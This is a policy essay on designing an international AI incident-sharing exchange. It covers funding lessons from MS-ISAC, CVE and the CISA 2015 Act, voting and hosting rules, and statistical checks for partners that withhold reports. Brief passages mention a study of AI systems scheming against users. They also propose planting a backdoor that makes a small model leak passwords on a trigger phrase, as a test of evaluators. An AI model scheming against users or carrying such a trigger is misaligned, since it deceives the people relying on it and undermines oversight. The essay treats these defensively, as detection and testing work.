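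Inspection would be most useful after an incident. Inspectors could read the logs of the system that failed, interview the staff who ran it and check whether the developer had fixed the fault. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to negotiate limits with OpenAI, which an inspector with a legal right of access would not have had to do.

An international body's right to inspect AI developers would have to come from national law. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which own or license their nuclear plants and can order operators to admit inspectors. AI developers are private firms, and much of the evidence is in their logs or in what their employees know. Unless the host government passed a law requiring companies to admit inspectors, the body would depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation, as AISI does.

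Companies would worry about their trade secrets, a problem already familiar to trade officials. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea withheld details of its firms' costs because it said competitors could use them. Carnegie and Carson note that outsiders could not tell whether the country was protecting secrets or hiding a violation. A heavily redacted AI incident report leaves readers with the same doubt. They also found that better protection for business information led governments to submit more of it to the World Trade Organization. An AI body could let a few vetted specialists read a developer's full logs on its premises and publish only their conclusions.

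A small body would be easier to protect. Carnegie and Carson found that specialised organisations with few staff tend to handle secrets better than large ones, and that most secrets reach only a short list of named officials. An AI archive would still attract thieves, because it would put many developers' weaknesses in one place. It should never hold model weights, and it should delete the working details of an attack once developers have fixed the flaw and inspectors have finished with them.

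The founding agreement should assume that some government will eventually deny inspectors access. Developers should deposit fingerprints and safety results with every release, so that the archive is never more than one version behind when access ends. The body should keep copies in at least two countries, so that no single host country could block access to them all. A state that leaves should still have to provide access, for perhaps two years, to the logs of incidents that happened while it was a member. A hostile government could refuse, as North Korea did, but a developer with customers in the remaining member countries might hand over the logs if its government had not forbidden it.

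## Paying for and governing the exchange so that no single member can stop it

A shared archive has to pay for staff and computers every month, so a government that supplies most of its money can close it without breaking a treaty. Cybersecurity organisations faced this risk in 2025, when within seven months the US government cut funding for the main sharing centre for American states and cities, nearly let the contract for the world's catalogue of software flaws run out, and allowed a law protecting companies that share threat data to lapse.

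### How sharing centres and FIRST work

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) collects warnings about cyberattacks from organisations in one industry, such as banking or health care, and shares them with the other members. The Clinton administration proposed such centres in 1998, and American banks opened theirs in 1999. Most are non-profits. Members pay annual fees, usually scaled to their size, and elect a board that approves the budget and appoints the managers.

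If a member bank finds an intruder on its network, it sends the centre technical traces, such as the address of the attacker's server, and can ask to stay anonymous. Analysts remove anything that would identify the bank, compare the traces with other reports and warn the other members. Anonymity matters because many of them compete with the bank.

FIRST, which publishes the Traffic Light Protocol, works in a similar way across borders. Its members are several hundred teams that respond to computer incidents for companies, universities and governments. A new team needs existing members to sponsor it and check how it protects information. The teams elect ten directors for two-year terms, five each year, so a single election cannot replace the whole board. No government has a veto, but FIRST is incorporated in the United States and suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export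 rules.

### MS-ISAC loses its federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves American state and local governments, including their schools, hospitals and police departments. Federal funding that began in 2005 let it offer its services free, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026).

In March 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funded MS-ISAC, cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget, according to NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The one warning sign came a month earlier, when CISA reportedly ended its funding for a similar centre for election offices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. The government announced the MS-ISAC cut on 11 March, but the Center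 for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* dates the non-profit's own emergency funding from 6 March, so the centre had no useful notice period.

The non-profit spent about $1 million a month keeping MS-ISAC running in 2025. It introduced membership fees in June, and its remaining federal funding ended on 30 September. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by June 2026 membership had fallen 70%, from 18,574 organisations to 5,618. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their access as a result. Kentucky decided that membership was poor value.

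Fees are a fragile replacement for a large funder because each member that leaves increases the share the others must pay. A budget of about $20 million is roughly $1,080 per member when split among 18,574 members, but $3,560 when split among 5,618. No member pays exactly these amounts, because MS-ISAC has since cut staff and its fees vary by member size. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its lowest annual fee, for organisations with budgets under $25 million, was due to rise to $1,495 after the federal money ended. Of the 1,592 members in that tier, 254 get a discount or pay nothing.

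The federal government also made it harder for others to replace the lost funding. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) at first barred states and cities from spending federal cyber grants on MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 it allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several together, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security says in an undated press release, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that the grants can pay for membership, so the rule may have changed again. Senator Mark Warner proposed in June to restore the funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). In November, however, NACo still described MS-ISAC as having no federal money.

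The number of readers seems to have fallen more than the quality of the warnings. Staff cuts hurt analysis at first, but automation made up for them, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. The non-profit is selling memberships, so it has a reason to say this. Still, Cybersecurity Dive found only slight dips in the centre's three main sources of data, which is plausible if most of the organisations that left had been reading warnings without supplying much data.

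An AI exchange that charged for everything would probably lose its poorest members. Sierra Leone, for example, would stop receiving alerts, even though sending it one more copy costs almost nothing. Alerts should therefore be free to every partner government, and contributions should pay for the analysts and the archive.

### A legal protection with an expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies that share threat data with the federal government or with each other. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act shields them from antitrust claims and many lawsuits, and exempts the data they share from public disclosure laws. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years.

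| Date | What happened to the Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | It expired |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it after six weeks, until the end of January |
| End of January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal to 30 September, backdated to the first expiry |
| September 2026 | A short-term funding bill extended it to 11 December |

Congress renewed the Act in February (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*) and again in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so it is now due to expire on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

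Both parties, 35 business groups and the Trump administration's cyber officials want to renew the cyber information-sharing law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal unless Congress also restricts how officials may press social media companies to remove posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He can do so because the law expires unless Congress renews it. If it stayed in force until Congress repealed it, blocking legislation in the same way would preserve it.

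Sharing slowed but did not collapse when the Act first lapsed, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Companies were less willing to tell the government about threats and involved their lawyers more often. Baker McKenzie's *CISA liability protections terminate* relays a former defence official's prediction, made at the time of the lapse, that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". The security chief of the health sector's ISAC saw almost no effect on sharing among its members, as Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* reports. Michael Daniel, who leads a threat-sharing group for companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

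These are the impressions of people who mostly want the Act renewed, and none of them gives a count of what companies shared before and during the lapses. But they agree that companies that already trust one another kept sharing. Legal protection seems to matter more for sharing with government and for organisations that have not yet started sharing.

The best available counts are for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service through which computers exchange signs of attack, such as the addresses of malicious websites. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows that participants shared 9.9 million items in 2021 but only 0.8 million in 2022. One federal body that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing, partly over unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop. The total recovered to 10.3 million in 2024 because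 a single company joined and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. By then, the number of participants had fallen to 105, from 304 in 2020.

The Act was in force throughout those years, so one contributor's departure did far more measurable damage than anyone has traced to the lapses in legal protection. The number of items is a crude measure, since a million outdated addresses may be less useful than one fresh warning, but it shows how heavily the service depended on one source. CISA had also not prepared for the Act's expiry. Four days beforehand, its inspector general reported that the agency had no approved plan for the service, which cost about $1 million a month.

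The 2015 Act would be a weak foundation for an international exchange even if Congress made it permanent. It does not specifically cover AI, though Daniel thinks its definitions could stretch to much of what developers need to share. He would add terms such as distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Act also excludes foreign powers from the bodies it authorises companies to share with, so an American developer could not safely rely on it when sending a warning straight to the British government.

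Each member of an AI exchange should therefore pass its own law protecting developers, victims and researchers who report to any partner or to the shared body. The law should have no expiry date, and it should permanently protect any report made in good faith. It should not excuse the conduct that caused the incident, or a company could escape liability by reporting it. CNAS accepts that security laws need regular review. The legislature can schedule reviews without making the law lapse if one runs late.

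### A catalogue that everyone used and one government paid for

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, so that a hospital in Nairobi and a software company in Seattle can tell they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

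In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program was about to expire. The $57.8 million contract was due to end on 16 April, and that day CISA announced that it had used an option to extend it for 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. In a statement quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE credited "incremental funding" and an outpouring of support over the previous 24 hours.

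CVE already had a mixed board. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August list people from CISA, MITRE and software companies such as GitHub and F5, along with others with no company given. Such a broad board is useful for settling technical questions, but it gave the programme no money to continue if the contract ended.

Several alternatives followed. Supporters of the programme set up a non-profit CVE Foundation to give it independent finances and global governance, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. Luxembourg's incident response centre started GCVE, in which independent organisations issue numbers without asking a central office. In May 2025 the EU agency ENISA opened a European database of flaws, which EU law already required before the scare.

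ENISA also became a "root" within CVE, an organisation that supervises others that issue numbers. By August 2026 it oversaw twenty of them, eight of which had moved from MITRE, according to Bada (2026), in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*. NATO's communications agency was among the newcomers. If American funding stopped, these organisations would still have a European supervisor and would probably find it easier to continue together.

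The United States still leads the programme. CISA published a plan to improve the catalogue's data in September 2026 (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). In June legislators were preparing to write the agency's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). That would make the programme harder to abandon suddenly, but it would also tie the catalogue more closely to one government. Officials also worried that rigid rules could stop the programme adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

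An AI exchange could copy this division of labour from the start. The authority that first hears of an incident would assign it a number from a block reserved for its government, so no central office could halt the numbering. Two governments might sometimes number the same incident separately, but linking the entries later would be a smaller problem than having no numbers during an emergency.

### How large a reserve has to be

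Suppose a member pays half of an exchange's annual budget of 10 million, gives three months' notice that it will stop, and takes twelve months to replace. The exchange then has nine months without 5 million a year of income:

Reserve = annual contribution × (months to replace − months of notice) ÷ 12

This gives 5 million × 9 ÷ 12, or 3.75 million. The formula works only if the member keeps paying until its notice period ends. The United States had not paid WHO all it owed when its notice period ended, and MS-ISAC got no useful notice, so a cautious treasurer would plan for payments to stop immediately.

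| Who leaves | Reserve if they pay during the notice | Reserve if they stop at once |
|---|---|---|
| One member paying 50% | 3.75 million | 5 million |
| One member paying 30% | 2.25 million | 3 million |
| One member paying 20% | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| Three members paying 20% each | 4.5 million | 6 million |

A cap on each member's share lets the exchange build its reserve sooner. If the exchange saves 5% of its budget every year, it needs seven and a half years to save 3.75 million but only three to save 1.5 million. At the 4% annual risk assumed earlier, the largest payer has a 26% chance of failing during the longer period and an 11.5% chance during the shorter one. The last row of the table shows that a cap protects the exchange less when a shared political shock drives out several members together.

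The United Nations caps any country's share of its regular budget at 22%, the share assigned to the United States. Late American payments have still contributed to repeated cash shortages. An AI exchange could set its cap at 20% and collect each year's contributions before the year begins. If a member then stopped paying, the exchange would still have money for the months already covered, and the treasurer would know about the gap early.

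The cap should also apply to companies. Anthropic or OpenAI could easily pay for the whole exchange, but analysts would find it awkward to publish damaging conclusions about a company that paid half their salaries.

### Votes, seats and hosts

A member can also stop an organisation by blocking decisions that require consensus. The World Trade Organization appoints the judges on its Appellate Body by consensus. The United States began blocking appointments during the 2010s, and in December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case. Staggered terms did not help, because the members could not fill the vacancies as each term ended.

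Weighted voting can give one member a veto even if the rules don't mention one. If a decision needs a share q of the votes, any member with more than 1 − q can block it. Major decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85%, and the United States holds about 16.5%, just enough to block them alone. In a ten-member exchange with one vote each and a two-thirds rule, it would take four members to block a decision.

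The rules also need to specify what happens when members cannot agree, since a member that wants to cause trouble will aim for deadlock.

| Decision | Who decides | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Send an alert | The duty officer, without a vote | The alert goes out |
| Approve the budget | Two-thirds of members | Last year's budget continues |
| Fill a board seat | A majority of members | The current holder stays |
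| Release a government's sensitive file | That government | The file stays closed |

The last row preserves originator control, so a government can block the sharing of its own information but cannot stop the exchange. Board members should serve fixed terms of perhaps three years, with a third of the seats open each year, and their governments should not be able to recall them. A new administration could still pressure its own citizen on the board, but it would have to wait for the next vacancy to nominate someone else.

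The choice of host country matters because an ordinary non-profit must obey local courts and export rules, as FIRST had to in 2019. An international organisation usually signs a headquarters agreement in which the host promises not to search its archives or prosecute its staff for their official work. Switzerland has extended similar privileges to Gavi, an alliance of governments and private bodies that finances vaccines, so an AI exchange with company members might not have to be a pure treaty body. Because immunity would prevent a developer harmed by a leak from suing in the usual way, the agreement should offer independent arbitration instead.

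A host country that pays little of the budget and has no frontier AI developer has fewer reasons to interfere with the exchange. It could still interfere later, so to keep the exchange running, staff in a second country need a copy of the archive, the contact list, the software that sends alerts and the legal authority to use it.

Extra copies make a leak more likely. If each host has a 4% chance of leaking in a year, three full copies raise the risk to 11.5%. The exchange can avoid most of this risk by encrypting the sensitive files and dividing the key among three hosts so that any two can open them. One hostile host could then neither read the files nor lock the others out. The chance that two or more of the three hosts fail in the same year is about 0.5% if failures are independent, and about 1.3% with the shared political shocks described earlier.

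### Borrowing other organisations' sources

Funding and voting rules do not replace the information a hostile member withholds. Carnegie and Clark (2020), in *Security Through Solidarity*, argue that international organisations respond to hostile members by sharing more information with each other. Each organisation has different sources, and one that others rely on is harder for a single member to undermine.

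They tested this on organisations that lend for development, using agreements signed between 1956 and 2018. For each organisation and year, they counted new information-sharing agreements and recorded which kinds of information these covered. Organisations signed more agreements, covering more kinds of information, in years when a populist led one of their main member countries. A typical agreement is a 2018 memorandum in which the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Eurasian Development Bank promised to exchange economic and business information.

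The result shows that officials look for other sources, but a signed memorandum does not prove that they then received useful information. Development banks also have many substitutes, because several may lend to the same country and keep their own files on it, whereas no other organisation has a copy of OpenAI's internal logs.

Agreements would help more with harm that happens outside the laboratory. An AI exchange could get reports of failures in hospitals from the health sector's ISAC, of attacks on software from FIRST's member teams, and of incidents in Europe from ENISA. It should sign these agreements while relations are good, because an originator's consent may be hard to get later. It should also check where each partner's information comes from, because two partners that rely on CISA would both lose that source if CISA stopped sharing.

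Carnegie and Clark point out that everyone can see an unpaid bill, but outsiders rarely know what information a government holds. Better financial rules could therefore push a reluctant member to withhold information instead of money.

### What an AI sharing centre should copy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, the parent department of CISA. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked information and incident sharing second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness, and ranked a public library of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective. Several lead contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for companies that sell AI security services, though they have a less obvious interest in the sharing proposal than in the proposals on testing and audits.

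A centre under the Department of Homeland Security could start quickly and give American developers classified warnings that no international body would receive. But it would depend on the same department that stopped funding MS-ISAC, and foreign governments could take part only without a vote. It would work better as the American member of a wider exchange, alongside centres in Europe and Asia with their own staff and funding. The Frontier Model Forum could connect developers to all these centres under one set of legal terms.

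The centre cannot cap a member's share of the information as it can cap a member's share of the funding, which makes dependence on one country's information the harder problem. If American sources supply 80% of the reports, it would be absurd to discard most of them to reach a 20% limit. The centre can instead publish each source's share and treat anything above half as a reason to recruit victims, testers and other organisations as sources. CISA's inspector general criticised the agency for doing too little to recruit new sources after its largest contributor left.

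### The price of refusing a veto

Spreading control slows decisions, because ten governments will take longer than one to approve a new report format or dismiss a poor director. The delay matters little for a budget, and it would not affect alerts, which need no vote.

A more serious drawback is that the largest contributor may lose interest. An administration that could run its own centre has little reason to accept one vote in ten. As an invented example, suppose an exchange is worth 100 a year with the United States and 40 without it. With a veto, the United States is certain to join, but each year there is a 4% chance that it closes the exchange permanently. Without a veto, it may not join, but if it joins and later turns hostile, the other members still have an exchange worth 40 a year.

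| Arrangement | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|
| The United States joins with a veto | 443 |
| It joins without a veto | 466 |
| It refuses to join | 200 |

On these figures, refusing the veto is worthwhile only if the United States has more than about a 91% chance of joining anyway. If the annual risk of closure is 10%, the threshold falls to about 76%. It would fall further if an administration used its veto to extract concessions in ordinary years. The comparison depends heavily on the figure of 40. The other members need to concede less if they can collect more information for themselves.

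Other concessions would weaken the exchange less. The United States could have a guaranteed board seat, places for its staff and complete control over its own files. It would not need to pay more than 20% of the budget, because its money would be easier to replace than anything else it contributes. If it still insisted on a veto, the other members could accept on condition that any six of them may continue as a new body under the same rules. The new body would have the mirrored records, its members' share of the reserve and the right to go on sending alerts.

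## Detecting a partner that withholds or distorts reports

A member with no veto can still weaken an exchange by sending fewer or less accurate reports. Suppose a partner normally sends 12 incident reports every six months, then sends only 4. AI systems in that country may have become safer, the office that finds incidents may have lost staff, or ministers may have told officials to withhold reports.

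Changes in AI use also affect the count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that raw counts mix the willingness to report, the amount of use and the rate of harm per use. It estimates that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, with bad responses in 2.4 million of them, and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by almost half while total harm rose. These are rough estimates that treat every chatbot like ChatGPT, but they show how two honest governments could describe the same trend in opposite ways.

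Incidents can also go unreported without anyone hiding them. A report reaches a partner only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI contributed, writes it down and tells an office that will pass it on. Partners therefore need checks that help distinguish deliberate withholding from an unintended failure at one of these steps, and they should start with those that need the fewest resources.

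### Test messages and nil reports

Test messages take almost no effort to send. The shared body sends them at unannounced hours and records how long the partner takes to answer. A reply shows that someone staffs the channel, but officials ordered to withhold incidents can still answer them.

A nil report is a statement, due on a fixed date, that an office looked for incidents and found none. Spanish hospitals send one in the first seven days of each month if they have found no cases of acute flaccid paralysis, the sudden limb weakness that polio can cause. According to *Acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance*, health officials use the completeness and punctuality of these forms to judge the quality of the surveillance system. *Converting the existing disease surveillance from a paper-based to an electronic-based system* describes a weekly form in Lebanon that includes a count for each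 disease and the name and contact details of the person reporting. An AI exchange should also require a name, because an official who would leave out a report may hesitate to sign a false statement.

An office can still report that it found nothing without having looked. Polio programmes guard against this by counting cases of paralysis from other causes, which never disappear. A country whose doctors are looking properly should find at least two such cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15, according to *Surveillance to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication*. If a country finds fewer, its report of no polio is weak evidence that it has none.

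Partners sharing AI incidents could attach counts of minor incidents and near misses to every nil report. A country that uses many AI agents should regularly record blocked payments and agents stopped at the limits of their permissions. Nobody knows the normal rate of such events yet, so each partner would need a year or two of figures to establish its own.

Occasional searches of records can test whether reports of zero incidents are accurate. After a polio scare in the Chinese province of Sichuan in 2019, health officials required daily or weekly reports even when there were no cases, and searched 31.6 million medical records. They found 289 people with paralysis, including ten who were missing from the surveillance system but did not have polio, according to *Analysis of a Sabin-Strain Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine Response*. An AI institute could search the incident logs of a few hospitals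 and banks in the same way, though only with its own government's support.

### Whether a fall could be chance

The Poisson model gives the chance of seeing a particular number of events if they occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!. For a partner that averages 12 reports in six months, the chance of 4 or fewer is

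e⁻¹² × (1 + 12 + 72 + 288 + 864) ≈ 0.0076, or about 0.8%.

A fall that large deserves a question. But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Expected reports | Actual reports | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady use, unrelated incidents | 12 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Use of AI has doubled | 24 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Incidents come in groups of four | 12 | 4 | 20% |
| A partner that reports little | 2 | 0 | 14% |

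If use has doubled and each use is as risky as before, a partner that sends its usual 12 reports is as suspicious as one whose reports fell from 12 to 4 while use stayed the same. But if a single software flaw typically produces four reports, a drop from 12 to 4 means one flaw instead of three, which is unremarkable. A partner that averages two reports every six months would have to send none for about 14 months before the probability of such a gap occurring by chance fell below 1%. Including near misses would raise the counts and make changes easier to detect.

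Frequent checking also produces false alarms. If ten honest partners each average 12 reports every six months and the exchange checks the counts after each period, there is a 14% chance each year that at least one partner will fall to 4 or fewer by luck. Over five years the chance is 53%.

### Comparing reports with an independent list

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of incidents. Suppose a partner reported 20 incidents last year, an independent source lists 15 in the same country, and 10 appear on both lists. The partner reported two thirds of the incidents that the other source found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the total was about 30:

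Total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The next year the partner reports 8 incidents, the independent source again lists 15, and only 3 appear on both lists. The estimated total is now 40, and the partner's estimated coverage has fallen to 20%. If its real coverage had not changed, a drop this large would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The exchange can therefore say with some confidence that coverage fell, but not by how much, because 3 matches out of 15 are compatible with coverage anywhere from 4% to 48%.

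The calculation assumes that both lists use the same definition of an incident and cover the same place and period, and that analysts recognise every match. It also assumes that all incidents are equally likely to get onto a list, and that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Publicity breaks the last two assumptions, because a famous incident is likely to reach both a journalist and a ministry.

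Suppose that 60 incidents occurred and 20 of them made headlines. The partner reports 16 of those 20 and 4 of the other 40. The independent source lists 12 of the 20 and 3 of the 40. About 10 incidents will appear on both lists, nearly all of them ones that made headlines. The three counts are the same as before (20, 15 and 10), so the formula again gives a total of 30 and coverage of two thirds, but the partner actually reported only one third of the incidents.

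The opposite error can make an honest partner seem to be withholding reports. If the partner mainly reports laboratory incidents while the other source collects consumers' complaints, few incidents will match and the partner's coverage will seem low. Missed matches also lower the estimate. If analysts had recognised only 8 of the 10 matches in the first example, estimated coverage would have dropped from 67% to 53%. Shared reference numbers for incidents would prevent many missed matches.

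Epidemiologists recommend using at least three lists, because two are not enough to show whether the lists are independent of each other, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. *Completeness of tuberculosis (TB) notification* linked disease registers in six European countries. After allowing for cases missing from every register, it estimated that official notifications covered 98% of cases in Denmark but only 77% in Portugal and Finland. But the method gave an implausibly high number of hidden cases in Croatia, and it did not work in Slovenia, where one university hospital housed most of the services behind the registers and the lists were almost identical.

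Cross-checking can still expose a very weak reporting system. In the Italian region of Marche, routine telephone surveillance caught only an estimated 14% of children's paralysis cases, while hospital records caught 86%, according to *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis*. These health studies measured gaps in routine reporting, not deliberate concealment. The clearest parallel for concealment is the North Korean nuclear case, in which inspectors' samples contradicted the country's plutonium declaration.

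A government that knows which list its partners use can defeat the check by reporting everything on that list and nothing else, so that its coverage appears to be 100%. The shared body should therefore also use sources the partner cannot see, such as reports from victims in other countries, and compare them with the partner's reports only after the partner's reporting deadline.

### How good the public lists are

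The best-known public list, the AI Incident Database (AIID), depends on a small number of volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that the AIID held 657 incidents in May 2024 and that four named people had submitted about half of them. By 2026 it had grown to 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after seeing an incident in the news. If one busy volunteer stopped, the number of incidents listed for a country could fall even though nothing had changed in that country.

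The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger, with 9,218 incidents, because software collects and sorts its news reports. But articles about the same event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart, and general articles about a trend can count as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

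The two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, so analysts should not treat them as independent. They also rely mainly on English-language sources, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes, which makes them a better check on the United States than on Kenya or Japan. Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI raises the number of reports, while familiar kinds of failure gradually stop being news.

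Users' posts on social media could provide a third list. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) used posts on X to find cases of AI systems scheming against their users. The paper acknowledges that many people would not recognise such behaviour or could not share it for confidentiality reasons, and that only developers' internal monitoring data could reveal the true rate.

Company disclosures are a weak check on a partner's reports. US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The study could not cover private companies such as OpenAI and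 Anthropic. If a filing describes an incident that a partner government never reported, the exchange should ask why, but it can infer almost nothing from a filing that mentions no incidents.

All these sources are better for finding missing reports than false ones. News-based databases lack the activity logs and system details that analysts would need to check a stated cause, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Honest observers can also disagree about how severe an incident was.

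The direction of the errors is more informative, as it was for populist governments' greenhouse gas figures. If honest mistakes are equally likely to make an incident look milder or worse, the chance that ten independent honest mistakes would all make incidents look milder is about one in a thousand. Analysts should use final reports for this test, because early ones often understate harm that victims are still discovering.

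### When two institutes test the same model

A second institute can check an evaluation finding by repeating the test. This takes skilled staff, computing time and access to the same version of the model, and even honest institutes often get different results.

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On school mathematics problems, Singapore recorded a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. After sharing their code and logs, the three teams traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the American score was more than nine points above the British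 one, largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model.

Tests of AI agents are harder to reproduce. In the network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, institutes used two other AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely. These judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The real disagreement may be higher because the reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) explains. In the cybersecurity part, agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

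The closest test of reproducibility came in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes gave three models the same office tasks, using the same scoring criteria but separately built software. The table shows one model's results on the six tasks that Singapore designed.

| Share of 60 runs | Singapore | South Korea |
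|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Fully safe | 100% | 98.3% |
| Both | 58.3% | 35.0% |

The two institutes almost agreed on whether the model protected sensitive data, and both found it the safest of the three models. They differed on whether it completed the task. A minister who saw only the last row might suspect that one institute had manipulated its results.

A gap of five or even twenty points between two partners' scores is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty. Partners should agree on settings and an acceptable difference before testing, and compare logs when the results fall outside it. A second institute can often save money by re-marking a random sample of its partner's logs instead of repeating the whole test. A partner's refusal to show any logs, even on a confidential visit, is more worrying than an unusual score.

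### Drills with planted cases

A drill tests the whole path from the first report to the exchange. With the partner's prior consent, the shared body and one or two trusted officials on the partner's side submit an invented incident through an ordinary channel, such as a hospital's reporting form. They check whether it reaches the other partners on time and with its main facts intact. The trusted officials can stop the drill before anyone shuts down a real system.

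Suppose the exchange runs four drills a year with each partner and investigates any partner that fails two or more. A partner that forwards 90% of cases would be investigated about 5% of the time, and one that forwards only 20% would be investigated 97% of the time. Four drills are therefore enough to separate very good partners from very bad ones, but too few to detect a small decline.

Planted cases can also test evaluators. The shared body could alter a small open-weight model so that it leaks passwords when given a particular phrase, then ask every institute to examine the model. An institute that used to find such flaws but now misses them may have lost its experts.

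Drills are the most burdensome of these checks because they take up the time of people who handle real emergencies. They are also better at revealing weak procedures than at revealing political interference, because a government that wants to hide embarrassing incidents can still report every harmless one. Some of the invented cases should therefore involve a prominent domestic company or a government department.

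### Raising a suspicion

The 0.8% from the Poisson calculation is the chance that an honest partner would send 4 reports or fewer, not the chance that a partner who sends so few is honest. Suppose that in any half-year a partner has a 2% chance of withholding two thirds of its reports, in line with the 4% annual risk assumed earlier. Of 1,000 half-yearly counts, about 13 from withholding partners and 7 from honest ones would be 4 or lower, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. If incidents come in groups of four, there would be about 15 true alarms and 195 false ones.

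No member should accuse another based on a report count alone. A false accusation could embarrass the officials who most want to cooperate and give a hostile minister an excuse to withdraw from the arrangement. Using several checks together can narrow down the possible explanations for the count.

| Check | Fewer incidents | Weaker detection | Deliberate withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nil reports | On time, with believable minor cases | Late, or with few minor cases | Often on time, with minor cases but no serious ones |
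| Share of independently known incidents reported | Steady | Falls for most kinds of incident | Falls mainly for embarrassing incidents |
| Planted cases | Arrive | Often go missing | Arrive unless they look embarrassing |

The least hostile way to ask about missing reports is to ask every member. Every six months, the shared body could send each member a list of incidents that other sources place in its country and that have no matching report. The member would say which ones it had recorded under another number, which fell outside the definition, which it had not known about and which it could not discuss. WHO's requests for verification are broadly similar. Because every government would get a list, including the one that first raised the concern, receiving one would not imply suspicion. The lists should not reveal confidential sources, or a hostile government could use them to find informants.

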